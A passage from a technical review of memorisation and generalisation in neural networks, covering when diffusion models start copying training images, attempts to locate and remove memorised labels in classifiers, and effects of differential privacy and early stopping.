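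A map also describes only one network. A more direct test would compare maps of the same image, epoch by epoch, from networks trained with and without it. If a patch of snow beside the bobsled affected the prediction only in networks trained on that photograph, and only after epoch 60, this would be evidence that they had memorised the picture late, and by means of the snow. Feldman and Zhang's design would supply both groups of networks, but nobody seems to have made the comparison. Zheng and Jiang's method comes closest because it attributes the memorisation score rather than the prediction, but they applied it only to fully trained networks.

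## Whether image generators show two separate time scales

Image generators allow a more direct test of the late-phase view than classifiers do, because a generator can reproduce a photograph it has memorised. With a classifier, researchers have to use its labels to infer what it has memorised. With a generator, they can count the copies at each checkpoint and check how the size of the training set affects when copying starts.

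### Learning to remove noise

A diffusion model trains on images to which random noise of strength σ has been added, and learns to estimate the original. The loss is the squared difference between the estimate and the original. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Several originals could have produced the same noisy picture, and the estimate with the lowest expected loss is their average, weighted by how likely each one is. If the n training images are the only possible originals, the best estimate for a noisy picture x is

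D(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_n x_n

where each weight wᵢ is proportional to exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2σ²). Suppose the squared distances from x to two training images are 100 and 110. With σ = 10, their weights are 51% and 49%, so the estimate is a blend. With σ = 1, they are 99.3% and 0.7%, so the estimate is practically the nearer training image. Generation ends at low noise, so a network that fitted this loss perfectly would finish at a training image nearly every time. It can produce new images only if training stops short of the perfect fit or the network is too small to reach it.

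### Good images at one time, copies at another

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured when each ability appears. They trained networks on 128 to 32,768 faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, reduced to 32 by 32 grey pixels. To measure quality, they generated 10,000 faces at each of 40 points in training and compared their statistics with those of real faces. They counted copies using the one-third rule described earlier. Other cut-offs gave the same relationship between copying and dataset size.

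For a network with four million weights, image quality levelled off at about 100,000 steps, regardless of how many faces it trained on. Copying began after about 300 steps for each image in the training set. The table applies these figures to three sizes of training set.

| Training images | Good images from step | Copies from step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 100,000 | 307,000 | 3 |
| 8,192 | 100,000 | 2.5 million | 25 |
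| 32,768 | 100,000 | 9.8 million | 98 |

With 1,024 training images, the network produced no copies at step 190,000, but 47.2% of its faces were copies by step 1.62 million. With about 330 images, copying would start at the same time as the faces began to look good, and with fewer images it would start earlier than that.

Bonnaire and colleagues found that larger training sets delayed copying even when each image came up as often as in smaller sets. They used every image at every step, with 128 to 512 images, and the delay still grew in proportion to the size of the set.

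### One equation, two groups of speeds

To explain the delay, Bonnaire and colleagues analysed a simpler network with a random, fixed first layer and a trained second layer. Learning in this network splits into independent directions, and the error remaining in each direction after time t is proportional to

exp(−λt)

The eigenvalue λ sets the speed. This is the one-layer equation from the single-process view, with λ in place of an example's share of the data. When the network is much larger than the training set, the eigenvalues that matter form two separate groups. The large ones hardly depend on n and determine how fast the network learns what all samples from the population have in common. The small ones determine how fast it fits the particular training images. They shrink roughly as 1/n, so the time to memorise grows roughly in proportion to n.

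Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, reached the same result for a wider class of simplified models. To copy an image, a network has to learn a pull towards it that acts only in its immediate neighbourhood. Slightly noisy versions of any one image make up only 1/n of the training data, so learning this pull takes a time of at least

constant × n/σ^ν

The exponent ν is 1 or 2, depending on which of two common types of model is used, so halving the noise level multiplies the time by two or four. In this account, even the most ordinary face is an isolated example, because no other face has exactly the same pixels.

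### Separate training sets, the same faces

Favero and colleagues also tested much larger networks, with about half a billion weights, on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. Again, the training time before copying started grew roughly in proportion to the size of the training set. A formula fitted only to sets of up to 2,048 images predicted this time for 16,384 images to within 12%. They found similar growth in a diffusion model for text and when they continued training Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, on small sets of captioned pictures.

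One experiment trained two models on sets of 2,048 CelebA faces with no photograph in common. At each checkpoint, both models generated faces from the same starting noise, with the same random values at every later step. For a long stretch of training, the two models produced nearly identical faces. Once the models began copying training images, the faces grew less alike, and each model's output moved closer to its own training set.

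This resembles the comparison behind the memorisation score, since each model shows what the other would have produced without its particular photographs. Before copying began, the choice of photographs made very little difference to the generated faces. The experiment compares only those faces, so it can't rule out small effects on individual training images. Favero and colleagues say the models had learned only part of the structure of faces at this stage, and that local details in these early faces were more coherent than the whole.

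### What a widening gap adds

A single accuracy curve with a plateau and a late rise is weak evidence for a separate phase, since one learning rule can produce that shape. Varying the size of the training set is more informative. Adding images delays when the model starts copying them but not when it starts generating good images, so the two times must depend on different things. Network width, in contrast, affects both times about equally. When Bonnaire and colleagues doubled the width, both times roughly halved. With enough data, the gap between the two times becomes so long that the exact cut-off for calling an image good or copied hardly matters.

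This is good evidence for two stages with an identifiable boundary, but not for two learning rules. In the one-layer model, one atypical example among n makes up 1/n of the data, so its error falls to 1% at t ≈ 4.6n, while the error on typical examples still falls to 1% at t ≈ 4.6. A single learning process would therefore produce a gap that widens as the dataset grows.

The lack of much between the two time scales is harder to explain on the single-process view. Since the data contain many degrees of rarity, one would expect starting times to be spread out. Bonnaire and colleagues derived their two groups of eigenvalues for data from a single bell-shaped distribution, without the rare subgroups found among real faces. A rare type of face might well fall into the gap.

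Classifiers show a weaker form of the same effect. According to Attri and Guth's formula, fitting random labels also takes longer relative to fitting true ones as the training set grows, but never more than about 3.4 times as long.

### When copying comes first

The gap can also disappear. Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, trained generators on grids of 36 black and white pixels. They divided each grid into groups and allowed only an even number of black pixels in each group. With groups of two, most of the generated grids obeyed the rule after about 1,000 steps. Groups of three took about 10,000 steps and groups of four about 100,000. Copying started at about the same step whatever the rule. For N training grids and their standard network, that step was approximately

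35 × N^1.14

or about 460,000 steps for 4,096 grids. With groups of six, networks trained on 1,024 or 2,048 grids began copying before they could learn the rule. Networks with 4,096 or more grids did learn it. No network learned the rule for groups of nine or more.

Generators therefore don't always generalise before they memorise. As with grokking, the order depends on which process is faster, and here more data leaves more time to learn the general rule. Wang and colleagues found the same two times in models that generate the grid one pixel at a time, as language models do with words. They attribute the start of copying to the number of updates per training example. But they kept the batch size fixed, so their experiment can't separate this explanation from an effect of dataset size itself. Bonnaire and colleagues ran a test that used every image at every step, and its result counts against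 the explanation based on updates per example.

Favero and colleagues saw a similar reversal with an artificial grammar whose full set of rules takes about 4,000 example strings to learn. With 256 training strings, their model produced valid strings only by copying, but with 16,384 it learned the rules before it started copying.

### Memorising before the first copies

Copying also starts gradually. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, outputs began to obey the rule abruptly, at the same time for all starting noises. But copying spread slowly, and the output from a given starting noise could go back and forth between a new grid and a copied one. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) likewise describes a gradual transition with a well-defined start, which comes sooner in larger models.

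Some memorisation happens before the first copies make it visible in the output. Bonnaire and colleagues found that, at every dataset size, training and test loss separated some time before copies appeared. In the pixel grids, even the new, valid outputs drifted closer to the training set before copying became noticeable.

*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* tracked loss curvature, the measure used earlier on classifiers, averaged over training images and over held-out images. On CelebA, curvature around the training images was already rising while the share of copies was still flat. The held-out average stayed close to it at first, and the two separated at about the step where copying began to accelerate. On ImageNet, the held-out loss kept falling throughout training, so it did not indicate copying. Curvature can be measured without generating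 thousands of images. But the paper proposes stopping training when the relative difference between the two averages peaks, and by then most of its models were already copying heavily.

The same researchers made one of the few measurements of self-influence over time. They took generators trained on 128 and 1,024 ImageNet images, removed the ten images each generator had copied most, and retrained without them. Including the ten images lowered the loss on them sharply early in training. This difference then levelled off, but grew quickly again as the share of copies approached 100%. The early start fits the single-process view, while the later surge looks more like a separate phase. The ten images were chosen because they were copied most, not because they were atypical. They also made up 8% of the smaller training set, so removing them together may have had a larger effect than removing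 one at a time.

### Which images are copied first

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) recovered training images from large commercial-scale generators, even though a model trained on hundreds of millions of images should rarely train long enough to copy them if the time to copying grows in proportion to the dataset. Many of the recovered images were duplicated in the training data, but Google's Imagen also reproduced three outliers that occurred only once in its training set. This suggested that the most unusual images might be copied first.

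Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues set out three possibilities. A model could memorise outliers first, because they account for most of the remaining loss once it has generalised. They connect this expectation with the classifier results of Feldman and Zhang and of Feng and Tu. The model could instead memorise examples made of common parts first, because training reinforces those parts more often. The third possibility is that rarity makes no difference.

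They tested these with the same kind of grammar as Favero and colleagues. Each string starts as one symbol. Each of four rounds replaces every symbol with one of four possible pairs, which gives 16 symbols at the end. To make some strings rarer than others, they gave the four pairs unequal probabilities in one round, with the probability of the k-th most common pair proportional to 1/k^α. With α = 1, the probabilities are 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%. If the unequal round is the second, which replaces two symbols, a string that uses the most common pair twice is 16 times as likely as one that uses the rarest pair twice.

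The models trained on 20,000 strings out of about 6.4 billion possible ones. For each training string, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues recorded the first checkpoint at which it appeared among 100,000 generated strings. On average, strings made of common parts appeared earlier. Duplication can't explain this, because every training string was unique. Inequality in the first round was an exception and made no clear difference to the order.

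They also looked for copied parts. If a share c of the generated half-strings occurs in the training set, and fair sampling from the grammar would give a share f, the estimated share of copying is

q = (c − f)/(1 − f)

For example, if c = 60% and f = 20%, q is 50%. This estimate rose before complete copies appeared, and it rose fastest for half-strings that used the most common replacement.

The models had been producing the different pairs in about the right proportions, but as copying began, they started to overproduce the most common pair and underproduce the rarer ones. The share of valid strings also dipped. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues call the resulting bland output "slop" and suggest that the network reuses capacity that had supported the rarer rules. The dip was smaller in larger networks, which is consistent with this explanation, but the researchers did not trace the change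 to particular neurons.

They found the same order in a model trained on 10,000 CelebA faces. They used the photographs' attribute labels, such as "bald", to estimate how common each face's combination of attributes was. On average, the model copied faces with common combinations earlier. The generated faces also shifted towards common attributes after they became realistic but before copying rose sharply, and this stage lasted longer in a smaller model. With only 1,000 training faces, the order was broadly similar but less regular.

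### Memorised but never generated

These experiments date memorisation by when an image first appears in the output, which favours common images. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues generated 50,000 faces at each checkpoint. When 1% of those are copies, at most 500 of the 10,000 training faces can appear, and they will be the ones the model produces most often. The model might already have memorised a rare face that does not appear in the sample.

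López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026), in *From Modes to Memories*, show that this can happen. They feed an image to the denoiser, feed the result back in, and repeat, always at the same noise level. If the model has memorised the image, the result should stay close to it even at high noise levels. The critical scale, σ_c, is the highest noise level at which it does. For a perfectly fitted denoiser, an image that makes up a small share θ of the data, at distance d from its only neighbour, has a critical scale of about

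d/√(2 ln(1/θ))

Doubling the distance doubles σ_c. Doubling the number of copies from one to two in 10,000 raises it by only about 4%.

They then trained models on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images plus a few added pictures from four sources, each repeated between 1 and 32 times. A picture counted as memorised if its critical scale, σ_c, exceeded that of 95% of similar pictures left out of training. Added pictures appeared among 100,000 generated images only if they had been repeated about eight times or more, whatever their source. The most unusual pictures counted as memorised by the σ_c test at far fewer repetitions.

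| Added pictures | Repetitions needed for detection by σ_c | Detected among those never generated |
|---|---|---|
| Other CIFAR-10 photographs | 8 | 25.6% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs of new classes | 8 | 22.0% |
| Photographed house numbers | 4 | 48.6% |
| Coloured handwritten digits | 1 | 88.2% |

Part of the delay that Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found for rare images may therefore be a delay in generating them, not in memorising them. How large a part is unclear, because López Amado and colleagues tested fully trained models, so their results don't show when the images were memorised, and because a coloured digit among photographs is far more isolated than a bald celebrity among other celebrities. Tracking σ_c for each training image across checkpoints would help to separate the two delays.

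### Copying a picture and memorising a label

The order of copying seems to contradict the classifier results, in which the memorised images are mostly atypical. Much of the conflict arises because memorisation means different things for classifiers and generators. A classifier can work out an ordinary frog's label from pictures of other frogs, but a generator can't work out the frog's exact pixels that way. It has to memorise the picture to reproduce it, and it can do so sooner because it has already learned the parts that the picture shares with others.

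A classifier tends to be slow to fit the label of an atypical image, such as a bobsled photographed from above, and a generator tends to be slow to reproduce the image, if it ever does. The classifier fits the label of an ordinary frog image early, and the generator reproduces that image early, but only the generator has memorised it. Gradient coherence could explain the order in both kinds of model, since many examples reinforce common features in each.

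Classifiers and diffusion models differ more in what happens when they fit all their training data. A classifier can fit every training label and still do well on new photographs. Favero and colleagues point out that this isn't true of a diffusion model, because the target it fits at low noise differs from the true one around every training image, not just around a few wrong labels. The closer the model comes to a perfect fit, the less it can generate beyond its training images.

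## Whether memorisation can be removed without harming generalisation

Even if memorisation has no separate phase in training, it might still be a separate function that researchers could remove without harming generalisation. Attempts to do this have worked fairly well for deliberately mislabelled images. Fewer tests have used rare images with correct labels, and in most of them removing memorisation harmed generalisation.

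### Searching layers and neurons

*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023) tests the common belief that networks memorise in their last few layers. The researchers trained several networks on CIFAR-10, MNIST and photographed house numbers, usually with 10% of the labels wrong.

Maini and colleagues first compared, layer by layer, the total gradient from the mislabelled images with the total from the correctly labelled ones. Throughout training, the two had about the same magnitude, although there were nine times as many correctly labelled images, and no layer stood out. The wrong labels therefore affected the weights long before the network had fitted them. They suggest that Chatterjee's coherent gradients explain these results, an explanation that fits the single-process view.

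In a small network on CIFAR-10, the two gradients pointed in nearly opposite directions in every layer for most of the time the network was learning the wrong labels. Feng and Tu had instead found the two gradients aligned while their networks fitted wrong labels. The networks and training settings differed, but the conflict suggests that Feng and Tu's phase boundary may not be a general feature of training.

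Two further experiments looked for the layers that hold the wrong labels:

- **Rewinding.** Maini and colleagues rewound one layer at a time to an earlier checkpoint, as Stephenson and colleagues had done. Rewinding the last layers to a time before the network had learned the wrong labels hardly reduced accuracy on them. The layers that mattered most varied with the network and the dataset.
- **Retraining.** They reset one layer to its random starting weights, froze the others and trained that layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, which the retrained layer had never seen. The other layers must therefore have held enough information to reproduce them.

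For each of 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled images, they then switched off the most important neurons one at a time until the prediction changed. This took 5.1 neurons on average for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. The neurons were in similar layers for both groups.

Maini and colleagues conclude that a few scattered neurons memorise each example. The small number of neurons needed to change a memorised prediction could also mean that the prediction is fragile. If a network has memorised the label "ship" for a picture but has also learned strong evidence that the picture shows a frog, a small loss of support for "ship" may change its answer, even if that support is spread across many neurons.

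### Giving memorisation its own neurons

Maini and colleagues also tried to separate memorisation from generalisation during training, using a method called example-tied dropout. Some neurons in each layer are active for every image. Each image also has a small set of extra neurons that are active only when the network trains on that image. After training, the researchers switch off all the extra neurons. The table shows accuracy before and after this step, with 10% of the training labels wrong.

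| Dataset | Correctly labelled training images | Mislabelled training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9% → 90.8% | 99.3% → 3.1% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% → 99.2% | 100% → 0.1% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| House numbers | 99.9% → 95.8% | 99.6% → 1.4% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

The network fitted almost none of the wrong labels, and its test accuracy rose slightly. A network trained with ordinary dropout and a sparse network with a similar share of active neurons each still fitted at least 99.5% of the wrong labels on CIFAR-10, so having fewer active neurons doesn't explain the result.

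The network also forgot roughly 9% of the correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, most of them unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled in the original dataset. The rise in test accuracy reflects both the benefit of forgetting wrong labels and any harm from forgetting useful rare images, and the experiment can't separate the two.

A stricter separation seems to do more harm. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes an experiment on language models in which repeated text could change only one group of neurons and all other text only another. The resulting model performed worse than a standard one even with all its neurons active, and removing the neurons reserved for repeated text did more damage as training went on. In example-tied dropout, by contrast, the permanent neurons learn from every image, including those the network memorises. The comparison supports the interdependence view, since the general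 part of a model seems to need what it can learn from memorised examples.

### Why rare images are harder to localise

Maini and colleagues repeated the layer experiments without added label errors. They counted an image as atypical if its C-score was below 0.5, meaning that fewer than half of the networks trained without that image classified it correctly.

As a group, the atypical images contributed about as much gradient as the far more numerous typical ones, just as the mislabelled images had. In the retraining experiments, two layers of the small network had seemed important for memorising mislabelled images, but no layer seemed important for memorising atypical ones. The network could regain high accuracy on the atypical images whichever layer the researchers reset and retrained on typical images alone.

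A likely reason is that atypical images share some features with typical ones. A layer retrained on ordinary bobsleds can supply part of what the network needs to recognise one seen from above, whereas a layer retrained on correctly labelled frogs does not help the network label a frog "ship". If so, memorising a rare image relies on general features, as the interdependence view holds, and leaves less for a researcher to remove.

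Maini and colleagues did not repeat the neuron search or example-tied dropout with the atypical group, so their figures for individual neurons apply only to planted errors.

### Removing weights that matter to few images

Memorisation could also occupy particular combinations of weights instead of particular neurons. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, looked for these using Fisher information, which measures how strongly a network's output responds to small changes in its weights. For N images it is an average:

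F = (1/N) × [F₁ + F₂ + … + F_N]

When averaged over N images, a weight change that affects the output for every image keeps its full strength, while one that affects only a single image is weakened by a factor of N. Keeping only the strongest directions in weight space should therefore preserve shared features and remove memorised details. This applies the reasoning behind coherent gradients to a trained network.

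Bernstein and colleagues trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 plus 500 images of random noise with random labels. When they kept about 45 directions in the first layer, accuracy on the photographs was close to its maximum, while accuracy on the noise images was below 30%. In the last layer, accuracy on the photographs and the noise images rose together as they kept more directions, so they could not separate the two.

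With 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, the method made the network recover some of the true labels. When applied to all layers at once, however, it separated correct labels from wrong ones only if the researchers calculated the Fisher information from correctly labelled images alone. Selecting those images requires already knowing which labels to distrust.

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) reports that a related edit suppressed memorisation in vision transformers and improved their validation accuracy. In language models, the edit disproportionately harmed arithmetic and factual recall, so useful abilities can evidently depend on weak directions too. The method separates what many examples share from what few share, so it would probably group a correctly labelled image of a rare bobsled with mislabelled images.

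### Random-label prediction heads

Becker and colleagues devised a way to follow memorisation without adding errors to the labels that the network learns:

1. Give every training image an extra random label, which stays the same throughout training. For ImageNet they used 100,000 possible labels, so about 13 images shared each one.
2. Attach a second output layer, the random-label prediction head, to the network's last internal layer.
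3. Train this head to predict the random labels, without letting its errors change the rest of the network.
4. Record its accuracy. Since the random labels have nothing to do with the picture's content, the head can succeed only if the network's internal activity still distinguishes individual images.

In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs, training and test accuracy began to separate at about epoch 20. Random-label accuracy started to rise slightly earlier and reached about 70%.

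Becker and colleagues trained a new head from scratch on each of the frozen checkpoints described at the start. Accuracy was still low for the early epochs, which showed that the network itself had changed during training and that the low accuracy wasn't simply due to the head having had little training.

This is some of the better evidence for late memorisation in ordinary training, because the network learned only the original labels. But the rise was gradual, and the learning rate was already falling by then. Random-label accuracy also differs from the memorisation score. The correlation between the two across CIFAR-100 images was only 0.08, although each image's random-label accuracy was stable when re-estimated. A network can keep enough detail to identify a particular image even if it could have classified that image correctly anyway.

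### Suppressing the random labels

The same head can be used to discourage memorisation. If p is the probability that it gives to an image's random label, the rest of the network receives a penalty that grows as p increases, in effect

λ × [−log(1 − p)]

where λ sets the strength. The head keeps trying to predict the random labels, and the rest of the network learns to make this impossible.

On ImageNet, the best setting raised test accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5%, while training accuracy fell. The gain disappeared when the researchers reshuffled the random labels every epoch, which left the head with nothing to learn. The gain therefore came from suppressing information about individual images, not from a side effect of the penalty.

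On CIFAR-100, even a weak penalty lowered the test accuracy of both a convolutional network and a vision transformer. The drop was smaller on a version of the test set without near-duplicates of training images, so those near-duplicates accounted for part of it. Becker and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-100 has too few images of each kind, so a network that can't use individual details relies on misleading features that happen to be common in the training set. Consistent with this, the penalty improved results on ImageNet only when they trained on a large part of the dataset.

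The CIFAR-100 result is weaker evidence than it first appears that memorising labels is useful. Training accuracy stayed the same while test accuracy fell, so by Feldman's identity the average memorisation score must have risen. The penalty removed traces of individual images from the last layer, but the network still fitted their labels.

Becker and colleagues found more direct evidence by training a network on a version of ImageNet in which some classes have very few images. With a strong penalty, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 images. Accuracy on larger classes rose only in some cases. This supports the interdependence view, although a small class is not quite the same as an unusual image in a large class.

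Memorisation also moved to earlier layers when the researchers penalised it in the last of twelve layers, and random-label accuracy rose in layers 2 to 6. Penalising every layer's output prevented this shift but did not improve test accuracy, and extra heads inside the layers still detected some memorisation.

Changing a network's design can also suppress memorisation of wrong labels. Batch normalisation, a standard component, rescales a layer's outputs using their average and spread in the current batch. In *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks*, Doan, Gu and Alouani (2026) found that networks with batch normalisation fitted wrong labels faster and more completely than networks without it. They estimate that in large batches it speeds up the fitting of an outlier by a factor of roughly (γ/σ)², where γ is a learned scale and σ is the spread. With a ratio of 2, the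 network would fit the outlier about four times as fast.

Penalising this ratio cut accuracy on the wrong labels from 100% to nearly zero, while accuracy on the other images stayed close to 100%. But Doan and colleagues found a trade-off as they strengthened the penalty. The effect on speed fits the single-process view, in which the delay before a network memorises depends on details of its training and design.

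### Good predictions inside networks that have memorised

Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, found that networks that memorise wrong labels still retain much of what they learned about the true classes. They call this latent generalisation. If memorisation destroyed that knowledge, removing the wrong labels afterwards would achieve little.

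A simple probe classifies new images from a hidden layer's outputs. For each recorded class, it takes the outputs for the training images, including the mislabelled ones, and finds the directions that account for 99% of the variation. It then assigns a new image to the class whose directions form the smallest angle with that image's output. The probe does not use the true training labels.

In one experiment, 80% of the MNIST labels were replaced with random ones. Some of these matched the true label by chance, so about 72% of all the labels were wrong. The trained network classified 34% of test images correctly, while a probe on its later layers classified over 80% correctly. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, the figures were 25% for the network and about 75% for the probe.

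The probe can work because random errors spread evenly across the classes. With ten classes, 28% of the images labelled as a given digit really show that digit, while each of the other nine digits makes up only 8%. The true class is still the largest group, and training does not push the probe to fit the exceptions.

Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, tracked the probe's accuracy during training. In most networks, the probe's accuracy and the network's both peaked early. Afterwards the network's accuracy fell sharply, while the probe's fell less and levelled off higher. An ordinary linear classifier trained on the same hidden outputs often lost accuracy along with the network, perhaps because it is also fitted to the wrong labels.

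They then transferred the improvement to the network itself. They reduced each class to one direction in the last hidden layer and used these directions as the weights of the output layer. In most cases, this raised test accuracy late in training without further training. In the networks they checked, accuracy on the recorded training labels fell to roughly the share of those labels that were correct. Changing one layer had therefore removed most of the memorised labels from the network's answers, although parts of them may still have been stored elsewhere.

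This is good evidence that late memorisation can leave general features largely intact. It supports the view that memorisation of random wrong labels can be separated from generalisation. However, the edit didn't help ResNet-18, the most modern network tested, and when networks were edited at epoch 40 and then trained normally, the improvement often faded.

Some of the latent generalisation did not come from training, since the probe did well above chance even on networks with random weights. With 80% of MNIST labels randomised, it did better on the random network than on the trained one, so the MNIST result at that noise level does not show that training preserved useful knowledge. At lower noise levels, the probe did better on trained networks.

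### Limiting the effect of every example

Differential privacy limits how much a trained network can depend on any one training example. For an image's own label, the standard definition implies

P(correct when included) ≤ e^ε × P(correct when left out) + δ

where δ is tiny and a smaller ε gives stronger privacy. This directly limits the memorisation score. Suppose networks trained without a picture classify it correctly 1% of the time. With ε = 1, including it can raise this to at most about 2.7%, so its score can't exceed about 0.017. With ε = 8, the formula gives a limit above 100% and rules nothing out.

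Differentially private training usually shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a fixed length, then adds random noise to each step. If the maximum length is 1 and the noise has length 50, the gradients from a thousand frog examples that point in the same direction still have a clear effect, but the gradient from a single bobsled example is lost in the noise.

*Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses differentially private training of a two-layer network. It uses the kind of data Xu and Chen studied, where memorising the noise in training images can help the network classify unusual members of the same class. As more privacy noise is added, the upper bound on test error rises faster for rare examples than for the data as a whole. The actual errors may not differ in this way, since the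 paper compares only upper bounds.

In their experiments on artificial data with almost no shared signal, ordinary training could still reach high accuracy by memorising patterns typical of each class, but private training could not. This further supports the idea that generalising to such examples depends on memorising others.

They also tested private training on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with ε = 8, classing test images as rare if they contributed most to the variation within their class. Accuracy was nearly the same for rare and ordinary images without privacy, but clearly lower for rare images with it. The private networks may have done worse on rare images simply because these networks learned less overall, since weaker training tends to reduce accuracy most on difficult images.

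### Stopping early

Early stopping is the simplest way to avoid memorising wrong labels. Ketha and Ramaswamy trained a network on MNIST with 80% of the labels randomised. It classified 34% of test images correctly at the end of training, but over 90% at its best checkpoint.

Early stopping works whenever a network fits wrong labels later than it learns general features. The late-phase and single-process views both predict this order, so the success of early stopping isn't evidence for one over the other.

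However, early stopping prevents all slow learning, including the useful kind. A network that has not yet fitted a frog mislabelled "ship" may not have fitted the bobsled seen from above either. According to Feldman's long-tail theory, leaving such rare images unfitted lowers accuracy on similar images, and image-removal experiments by Maini and colleagues in 2022 also suggest this.

Suppose further training would add 3 points of test accuracy by memorising rare images and remove 5 by memorising wrong labels. Stopping early would then be better by 2 points, but it would give up the 3-point gain. If cleaner data reduced the loss to 1 point, training to the end would be better. Held-out accuracy can show which option is better overall, but not how to keep the benefit of rare images while avoiding the harm from wrong labels. A small held-out set may also contain too few rare images to show what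 the network is missing.

Ketha and Ramaswamy found that, for one network on CIFAR-100, a probe on the fully trained network did better than early stopping at noise levels below 60%. This doesn't show that the network learned anything useful after the stopping point, since probe accuracy usually peaked early in their later experiments.

Early stopping can also fail completely when a network reverses the usual order and memorises before it generalises. In Power and colleagues' division task, stopping when held-out accuracy seemed to have levelled off would have left a network that had memorised the answers but not yet learned the rule.
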